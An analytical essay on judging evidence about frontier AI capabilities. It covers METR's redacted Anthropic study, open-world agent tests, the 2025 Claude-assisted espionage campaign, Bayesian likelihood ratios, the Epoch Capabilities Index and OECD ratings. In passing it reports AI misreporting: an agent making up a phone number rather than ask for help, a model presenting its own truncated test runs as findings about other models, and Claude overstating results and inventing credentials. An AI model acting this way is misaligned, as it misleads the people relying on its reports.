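How much an evaluator can publish may matter more than how much it can see. The narrow redaction categories that Anthropic announced in October did not apply to METR's study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they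 had found most informative.

A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but that the missing material could help competitors. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title that this justified withholding the material from publication but not from a parliamentary committee, and requested a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, since a confidential copy would let a second group check the reasoning without publishing Anthropic's secrets.

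Until then, the public has to rely on METR's judgement, so METR needs a letter grade too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes without qualification that it is not. Gyges points out that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR has few people for the job, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Bot Mutiny puts the staffing of the November study at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models.

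These are good reasons not to give METR an A. But METR also criticised Anthropic's survey, challenged its wording on the factor of two and told readers how much evidence was missing, which an evaluator that merely repeated the company's views would not have done. A grade of B seems fair for now, though METR has not yet published a finding that would force Anthropic to stop selling a product, which would be a harder test of its independence.

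Access to a developer's internal tools does not replace tests that others can repeat. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face and one of the researchers behind *Evaluation Cards*, makes this point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If METR's team made a mistake with material that nobody else can see, readers could not find it.

### Unreleased models

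Evidence about unreleased models nearly always comes from the developer or from people to whom the developer has given access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This makes the report much stronger evidence than four separate company statements would have been.

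But developers can also refuse to submit a model for outside testing. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. In December, the British government told Parliament that its AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". A tracker cannot tell from a general statement like this whether the institute tested any particular model.

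In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the MP David Reed asked about "the decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier AI model". The minister's answer neither confirmed nor denied this decision. A tracker who recorded the pause based on this exchange would be treating the premise of a question as a fact. The right grade for the pause on this evidence alone is a 6.

Readers can just as easily misread a lack of published findings. Transluce will study at least one internal-only OpenAI model but cannot publish results about it, so its report will omit any problems it finds with that model. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An entry for an unreleased model should therefore state who had access and what they were allowed to publish, along with what they found.

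When a company releases a model, outsiders can test the claims it made about the model before release. A tracker that keeps the original claims can count how many were accurate and use the result to set the company's letter grade. For example, if eight of a developer's ten checkable claims about unreleased models proved accurate after release, a B would be reasonable. But the count can include only models that the company went on to release. If it doesn't release its most dangerous models, its record on the others may be a poor guide to the accuracy of its claims about the dangerous ones.

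## What a demonstration or an incident proves

Trackers can sometimes use a single documented case to test a developer's claim without waiting for a full evaluation. If a company states that its model cannot do a task and a researcher records the model doing it, the statement was wrong. The recording may still show very little about how often the model succeeds or how much help it needs.

A demonstration shows that a task is possible for a particular model with the tools, budget and human help it had in that run. If an expert chose the task, supplied hints and restarted the system after every crash, the demonstration shows what the system and the expert can do together.

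An incident can show that people are using an ability outside a test, but its outcome reflects the user's skill as well as the model's ability. When hackers break into a company with the help of AI, their success depends on the model, their own experience and tools, and how well the company protected itself. An expert group might have managed with a weaker model, or with none. To find out what the model added, an analyst would need to know how the same people would have done without it, and that information is rarely available. The cause of an incident can also be uncertain, as it was for the deleted databases in *Scheming in the wild*.

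### Open-world evaluations

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend giving agents a few long, messy, real tasks and studying closely what happens, to make single cases more useful as evidence. They want such tests to complement benchmarks, which can overstate or understate capabilities.

Benchmarks can overstate ability because any task defined precisely enough to mark automatically can also be trained for. Test questions, or close paraphrases of them, also leak into training data. Benchmarks can understate ability when a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), a limit on requests or a badly designed button stops an agent that could otherwise do the task. Testers who run hundreds of tasks cannot step in each time, and they cannot spend much on any one task. By contrast, Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a single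 project in which its agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into software a computer can run.

Kapoor and colleagues describe five features of open-world evaluations:

- The agent works in a real setting, with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks, and its many steps depend on each other.
- Researchers set one task or a handful, so that they can examine each run closely.
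- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- Researchers judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs, rather than by a single score.

An evaluation doesn't need all five. The compiler project took place in a closed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues include it because it was one long task that people supervised and judged in detail.

### An agent publishes an iPhone app

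For their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle the accounts, forms, privacy policy and review process that come with publishing software.

The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete Apple's forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to intervene five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth intervention was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details the team had given it.

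The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. The team had told it to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30, and partway through the wait it found cheaper ways to check, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Setup took another $50 and about eight hours of human work, but someone who wanted to flood the App Store would have to do this only once. The $1,000 is therefore a poor estimate of what a second app would cost. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published.

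The logs also contained problems that the outcome did not reveal. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the team for one. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its App Store screenshots had obvious formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so publication in the App Store is weak evidence of quality.

The experiment proves that an agent could take a simple app from nothing to publication with one piece of avoidable help. It doesn't show how reliably agents can do this, since one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. It also doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection, because Apple raised no serious objections.

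The agent knew it was being tested. This matters a great deal in a test of honesty, because a model may behave better when watched, but much less in a test of ability, because a model cannot publish an app merely by wanting to look capable. Knowing about the test may still have affected some details of the agent's behavior. The team had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the phone number.

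### What such tests leave open

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly, and chance may affect a single run more than the choice of model does, so these tests cannot rank models. Judging the results requires experts and takes time. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), so analysts will miss things. The internet also changes, and an agent that repeats a task next year may look up how an earlier agent did it.

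Human help makes it harder to assign credit. Kapoor and colleagues counted the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault, but they admit this was a judgement call. Someone assessing how well the whole system works for an ordinary customer could reasonably count the crash as a failure.

They recommend that researchers state exactly which ability they are testing, record every human intervention and the reason for it, and analyse and publish the logs. They also recommend monitoring the agent while it works, doing dry runs beforehand and reporting the cost.

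The compiler shows why it is important to state which ability is being tested. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days. Critics found it poor compared with professional compilers. The first problem a user reported on its public page was titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the simplest program beginners write. Both groups had a point, because the project was strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks but weak evidence that they can produce software good enough to rely on.

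Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question. They did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways.

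Three failed runs alone rule out very little, because a system that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail all three about one time in 20. The logs make the evidence considerably stronger, because they show the same errors with both models. Both Opus agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and when AI reviewers criticised their papers, they added caveats instead of changing course. They also left more than half of their budget unspent, although the team had encouraged them to use it. It would be fair to record that these models could not do this kind of research with this software in mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues already plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

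### One success among many attempts

A demonstration is much less impressive if it follows 99 unreported failures. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a developer who submits many machine-written papers to conferences and announces only the acceptances. Luck plays a large part in which papers are accepted. When a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

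Anyone with enough time and money can get an impressive demonstration out of an unreliable AI system by running it repeatedly. If a system succeeds in 2% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 35th attempt and reaches 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) by the 100th.

The number of attempts also determines how much an analyst can learn from a success. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether a system succeeds half the time or only 2% of the time. If a tester tried once and succeeded, the likelihood ratio is 25 (50% divided by 2%), which is strong evidence for the higher rate. If the tester made 100 attempts and reports only that at least one worked, that result was almost certain at the higher rate, but it also had an 87% chance of happening at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.15, so the report barely helps the analyst tell the two rates apart.

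This calculation assumes that every attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. If the system instead always solves 2% of tasks and never solves the others, 100 attempts at one task still have only a 2% chance of producing a success. Testers should therefore report how many tasks they tried and how many attempts they made at each.

A reported cost can also leave out failed attempts. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The successful run cost about $50, but VentureBeat puts the whole search at about $20,000 and reports Anthropic's caution that the $50 figure reflects hindsight. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The $20,000 figure is the better guide to what a similar search would cost, although a search may also find other flaws.

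A 2% success rate can still matter a great deal if failures do the user little harm and successes are easy to recognise. A hospital could not use a system that succeeded in 2% of operations, but a criminal who can try 100 times unnoticed needs only one success.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic disclosed one of the best-known incidents of AI-assisted hacking, in which the hackers used its own model, Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* was published on 13 November 2025 as a full report and a shorter web summary. In mid-September, Anthropic had noticed a group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the campaign.

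Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. It also disclosed that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work. The hackers therefore had to check its results.

The 80% to 90% figure refers only to tactical work, though Anthropic left out the word "tactical" in its summary. The figure apparently excludes the work of building the system that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built this system and that building it was the hardest part of the operation. For example, if the intrusions took 100 units of work, of which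 Claude did 85, and people spent another 100 units building the system, Claude's share of the whole project would be 42.5%.

Other details changed as people repeated them. Anthropic first wrote in its summary that Claude made "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. CyberScoop opened its article by reporting that at least 30 organisations had been breached, although Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a few breaches.

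Security researchers complained mainly about what Anthropic had left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish these so that other organisations can check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Without them, outsiders could not look for other victims or confirm the campaign from their own records. Beaumont also thought the techniques were ordinary and that existing defences could detect them.

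Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but had similar concerns. Easterly wanted to know which tasks AI had really speeded up, how often people had intervened and how reliable the model's output had been. Those details would separate Claude's contribution from the hackers'.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with the company. This reasonably answers the charge that Anthropic failed to help defenders, but it doesn't help the public judge the claim, because nobody outside those agreements could examine the evidence.

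The amount of coverage did not make up for the lack of independent confirmation. The AI Incident Database lists 34 reports under this incident, including BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), which covers critics who called Anthropic's report exaggerated or even "made up". The campaign also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, but the entry cites the same single source for every technique, so it adds no independent confirmation. SC Media, a trade publication, listed what would normally confirm such a case: technical indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies.

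In December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath to Congress. The record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), adds several details that were missing in November. Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. It blamed China partly because of the hackers' targets and the network they used to hide their activity. The hackers also kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped work on Chinese national holidays. Graham confirmed that most of the intrusions had failed and that the hackers had used no fundamentally new techniques.

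Graham estimated that Claude had done the work of ten people under one human operator. Sworn evidence deserves more weight than a blog post because lying to Congress is a crime, but this was still Anthropic's account. Graham also used the case to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic supports.

If the hackers were experienced and worked for a state, as Anthropic believes, their success is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with Claude. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch it, and suggested that the group wanted attention. Graham said the group chose an American model because those were the best available. Nobody outside the group can confirm the motive, but a tracker can still use the incident as evidence without knowing it.

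The next substantial evidence was Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). By then the company had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This time it also published indicators of compromise. One new case, involving suspected Russian spies, overlapped with a July report by Microsoft on the same method of theft.

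Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the Russian case and gives some reason to trust the team that investigated the Chinese one. It does not confirm that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. A tracker could now record as probable that a group used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign and that a few intrusions succeeded. The 80% to 90% figure should stay in the record as Anthropic's estimate, along with a note that people built the system and approved the important steps.

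### When nothing happens

A lack of reported incidents may be evidence that an AI system can't do something dangerous. The strength of that evidence depends on how often incidents would occur if it could, and how many of them anyone would notice.

Suppose a capability would cause two incidents a year, at random times, and investigators detect one in five. On average they would detect 0.4 a year, or 0.2 in six months. The chance of detecting none in six months is

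*e*^(−0.2) = 0.82, or 82%.

A tracker should therefore expect to see no incidents in six months even if the capability exists. Someone who thought the capability was 50% likely to exist should lower that estimate only to 45% after six months without one. If the capability exists, the chance of seeing no incidents would fall to 5% only after about seven and a half years. Better detection would help, but even if investigators caught every incident, six months would pass without one 37% of the time.

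A lack of detected incidents is stronger evidence against a capability when that capability would cause incidents often. If it would cause 20 incidents a year and investigators detected one in five, the chance of detecting none in six months would be 14%. A tracker should therefore estimate the expected number of detected incidents before drawing any conclusion from their absence.

Reporting delays make recent months look quieter than they were. Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account two months later. If every incident took two months to become public, six months without news would cover only four months of events, and the chance of hearing nothing in the example would rise from 82% to 88%.

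It is also hard to know what share of incidents investigators detect. Anthropic caught the Chinese campaign within two weeks, but an average detection time would leave out any campaigns it never caught. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that more skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, in the cases it had investigated since December 2025. This is mildly encouraging evidence about how the models are used, but it is not evidence that they lack the ability, since Anthropic had safeguards in place to prevent such use. Attackers may also have preferred other models, or Anthropic may have failed to detect them.

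### When a case outweighs the developer's word

A single case can disprove a developer's claim that its model cannot do something. The case must involve the same model, and someone other than the person reporting it must be able to check the result. For example, if a developer says that its model cannot find unknown flaws in a certain program and an outsider uses the model to find one, the program's maintainers can confirm the flaw, and the developer's reputation then makes no difference.

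A single case should not outweigh a denial about frequency. If a company says that its agent deletes files without permission in one session in 100,000, a user who has lost files this way has not contradicted it. An unverified screenshot should not outweigh a denial that the developer supports with full logs, and a success in which a human supplied the difficult step should not outweigh a denial that the system has the capability.

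A claim that a model can do something is hard to disprove with one case, because an outsider's failed attempt may only reflect poor elicitation. But one good counterexample from another model, under comparable conditions, is enough to disprove a claim that only one model can do something.

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a large advance in both finding software flaws and building tools to exploit them. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by the security company AISLE, reports that some other models recognised the same flaws when given the relevant pieces of code with context and hints. This shows that understanding those flaws did not require Mythos. Finding them in a whole program without hints is harder, so AISLE's test doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about Mythos's ability to find flaws.

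Cloudflare, an internet company that tried out Mythos Preview, made a fairer comparison by running other leading models with the same software. The other models found quite a few of the same bugs, which is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was far better at finding them. The evidence for the claim about exploits is stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models build exploits, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance. A tracker should accept the claim about exploits, which the benchmarks support, and give less weight to the claim about finding bugs.

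A case reported only by a developer cannot independently confirm that developer's claims. The espionage campaign is evidence that people misuse Claude, but citing it to confirm what Anthropic says about Claude's hacking ability would use one Anthropic claim to support another.

Five things make a single case stronger, in roughly the order in which a tracker should ask for them:

1. Full logs let outsiders see what the system did and look for errors that the first investigators missed. When privacy or security prevents publication, a trusted outsider can read the logs instead.
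2. Disclosed help separates the system's work from that of the people around it. The account should cover hints, repairs and approvals during the run, and also the preparation beforehand.
3. A known cost tells readers who could afford to repeat the case. It should include the failed attempts, as the $20,000 for the OpenBSD search did.
4. Independent witnesses need their own access to the evidence. A victim that finds the attackers' traces in its records is a witness, whereas a newspaper that summarises the developer's report is not.
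5. Repetition turns a possibility into an estimate of reliability, as long as the testers count every attempt. It is most convincing when a different team succeeds with its own setup. If Kapoor and colleagues' agent published nine more apps in nine attempts, the lowest success rate compatible with the results would rise from 5% to 74%.

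## Combining conflicting evidence into one assessment

Full logs, independent witnesses and repeated trials strengthen a single case, but a tracker usually has several pieces of evidence on the same capability, and they often conflict. For example, a developer may announce that its model can do something, while an outside test shows that it mostly can't and benchmark scores fall in between. Analysts can combine such evidence into one published judgement in three main ways. They can assign explicit probabilities, merge test scores into an index, or ask experts to agree on a rating.

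### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

An analyst who uses explicit probabilities starts with how likely a claim seemed before the new evidence arrived, then adjusts for each item. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. The rule for updating them, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

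new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Evidence that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds that the claim is true, while a ratio below 1 lowers them.

The numbers in this example are invented. A tracker gives a 30% chance to the claim that a new model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. The developer then announces that the model can do this. Companies announce real achievements more often than false ones, but they also exaggerate, so the tracker gives the announcement a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability to 46%. Next the developer publishes a demonstration. The tracker gives that a ratio of 5, which raises the probability to 81%.

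This figure is too high if the two items are not independent. A company that has announced a success will usually find an example to show, even if the claim is false. Suppose that after such an announcement, companies publish a convincing demonstration 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false, because even an unreliable model succeeds occasionally. The demonstration then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 (90 / 60), and the probability that the claim is true is 56%.

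Finally, a team with no ties to the developer tests the model on programs the team chose, and confirms the claim. If such a team would get this result 80% of the time when the claim is true and 8% when it is false, the ratio is 10 and the probability rises to 93%. If the team had failed to confirm the claim, the ratio would have been 20 / 92, or about 0.22, and the probability would have fallen to 22%. A replication is valuable partly because it can lower the probability as well as raise it, whereas a company rarely publishes a demonstration of its model failing.

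The ratio of 10 also depends on how independent the team was of the developer. If the team used the developer's prompts and choice of programs, it could have repeated the developer's mistakes, and the ratio should be lower. For each new item, the analyst has to estimate how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the evidence already on file.

### Where the ratios come from

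A few likelihood ratios come from measured error rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and used simulated data to test whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also signalled an acceleration in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed.

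Even if the method never missed a real doubling, the likelihood ratio for an alarm would be only 1 / 0.38, or 2.6, which would raise the probability of a real doubling from 30% to 53%. The absence of an alarm could be more informative, reducing the same 30% to about 3% if the method missed 5% of real doublings. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

A tracker can calculate other ratios from its own archive. Suppose it holds 40 old developer claims, 30 that proved true and 10 that proved false. If outsiders had confirmed 24 of the true claims and one of the false ones, the ratio for an outside confirmation would be 80% / 10%, or 8. If they had confirmed one more false claim, the ratio would be 4. Few trackers have even 40 comparable claims that are now known to be true or false, so most ratios are at least partly guesses.

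Critics of the method object that it gives these guesses false precision, and the example supports them. Nobody should publish the 93% as if it were accurate to the percentage point, because different guesses would change it. A starting probability of 20% and ratios of 1.5, 1.2 and 5 would give a final probability of 69%, while a starting probability of 40% and ratios of 3, 2 and 20 would give 99%.

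Explicit ratios are guesses, but an analyst who writes "probably" has made similar guesses without showing them. Ratios also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Two analysts who arrive at 81% and 56% can see that they differ only on the demonstration, and can then look into how the developer chose it. They can't do this with a source grade such as C2, because no rule converts it into a ratio. The calculation takes time, so it makes most sense for the few claims that could change an assessment. The tracker should publish the range of answers along with the ratios.

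### How the ECI merges benchmark scores

Benchmarks produce enough scores for analysts to estimate from the data how much weight to give each benchmark. This is difficult because different models are tested on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The ECI deals with this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It borrows the approach from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

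expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

An invented example shows how the formula compares models that haven't all taken the same tests. Two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one, so its capability is 10 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the harder one's. The harder benchmark is therefore 20 points more difficult. Model B has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty and is 10 points above model A's. It should score about 88% on the easier benchmark.

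Epoch AI's software makes all these comparisons at once and also estimates the slopes. It produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI reports their average and a 90% interval. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures every other model relative to those two.

A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% contain little information about its capability. For example, the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. If a model's capability rises from 169 to 174, its expected score rises from 87% to 91% on WeirdML but only from 99.3% to 99.8% on ARC-AGI, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide.

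Because the software fits all the data together, new data can change the scores of old models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Fable 5.1 had risen to 166 by 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the newsletter's 11 November issue put Astra at 169. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a three-point revision equals more than two months of progress. Trackers should therefore compare models using scores from the same date.

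### What the index leaves out

The ECI does not account for price or speed, and Ho and colleagues think their benchmark selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only their favourable ones. Epoch AI therefore adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards that report every outcome.

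The original method also gives too much weight to benchmarks that overlap. If somebody split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would get almost twice the weight, although nobody had tested anything new. This is the same mistake as counting an announcement and its demonstration as separate confirmations.

The method's biggest simplification is to describe each model by a single number. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to recalculate a model's score from the benchmarks in one field. In Lee's figures, Astra scores 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Which model was better therefore depended on the type of work.

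### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. But when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the output by hand against the standard it expects of employees, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard on any task.

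A score of 65% means the output met 65% of the items on the grading list. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains in its account of the October round that a model may earn those marks on the easier items and still leave the hardest part of the job undone. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the output on every task if an employee had submitted it.

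The tasks require judgement, which automatically marked benchmarks seldom test. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. A model can have all these weaknesses and still get excellent benchmark scores.

Chance may also account for part of the gap. Mantell and Stewart report that the October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round was about as small, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about nine points. A 17-point gap would then be suggestive but not conclusive.

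Another test of professional work put the models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, though they called it bad at software engineering. Both rankings could be right, since Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, while Epoch AI chose tasks its own staff do.

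Comparing the two rounds is harder still. GPT-6 Astra scored 65% in October, and its successor matched that in November despite an index score about five points higher. The benchmark gains may not have carried over to Epoch AI's work, but Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered, which holds scores down. It had dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. If that task had stayed in with full marks, as one of 12 equally weighted tasks, Fable 5.1's October average would have been 68% instead of 65%.

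A tracker should not average the tie and the 17-point gap, because they are in different units and measure different things. The index is better for following progress over several years. A research institute choosing an assistant should give more weight to Epoch AI's tasks, even though there are few of them.

### The OECD's expert ratings

Some abilities have hardly any good tests, so neither an index nor measured error rates can help much. The OECD therefore relies partly on experts for its AI Capability Indicators, released in a trial version in June 2025. Three of the nine scales cover perception and movement (vision, object handling and robotic intelligence). The other six cover problem solving, language, creativity, social interaction, memory and learning, and critical thinking, which includes monitoring one's own thinking.

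Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information the way Google Search does, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how raters use benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems to find the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. Experts estimate performance where tests are missing, which is common at the higher levels. The rating describes the state of the art as a whole, so a particular system may lack some of the abilities at the rated level.

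In principle, AI reaches a level on an OECD scale only when it can handle every aspect of the ability up to that level. A system that met all but one of the requirements for level 4 would stay at level 3, however strong it was elsewhere. On the ECI, a strength can make up for a weakness. The index can therefore rise for a year while an OECD rating stays the same, and the rating can then jump when the last weakness disappears.

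The OECD developed the scales over five years with a core group of 30 specialists, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The reviewers found that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, so level 3 on one may not be equivalent to level 3 on another. They also found that some abilities overlap, that the benchmarks differ in quality from field to field, and that the scales do not properly account for groups of AI agents working together. The OECD also drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but left it out of the release.

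Expert judgement lets the OECD cover creativity and social interaction, which the ECI mostly omits. But outsiders cannot recalculate a rating based on expert discussion, and may not be able to tell whether the experts relied on the same few well-known results. Publishing each expert's rating before and after the discussion would make this easier to judge.

The age of the ratings is a more pressing problem. The OECD set them in November 2024, placing AI between levels 2 and 3 across the scales. It planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, monthly surveys of an expert panel from 2026, and work on new tests in 2027. The first full version is to follow once the OECD has a systematic way to update the ratings. The trial ratings are now two years old, and the best ECI score has since risen from about 137 to 174, or roughly three generations of models. Anyone who cites "level 2 to 3" should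 give the date, because the unchanged rating does not mean that AI capabilities have stayed the same.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

None of the three methods settles what to do when one organisation appears to contradict itself. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It added that some components of the research were becoming automated, with humans still involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

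Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

Reports of a dramatic change in staff's daily work and evidence of only a small change in the pace of research could both be true if AI greatly speeds up one part of the work. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of the time on a research project, and AI makes it five times faster. The whole project then takes 84% as long as before, which makes it only about 1.2 times as fast. Records of how long comparable projects took from idea to result, and of the staff and computing power each one used, would show whether this happened.

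Alternatively, AI may be preventing a slowdown. If research is getting harder, progress might have fallen from 14 points a year to 10 without AI. If AI added the missing four, the rate would look steady even though AI accounted for more than a quarter of the gains. Charts of past progress cannot settle this because they do not show what would have happened without AI. To test it, Google would have to assign AI tools at random to similar projects, and it might meet the same obstacle as METR, whose programmers increasingly refused to work without AI.

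The statements may also refer to different periods or different kinds of gain. By 26 November, Kan and colleagues were reviewing a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. If Kavukcuoglu had that model in mind, AI's contribution could have grown since the October report. If the gains were faster releases, as the headline suggests, each release could be a smaller improvement. Google could resolve this by publishing monthly figures from its internal index and applying the October report's tests to Neon.

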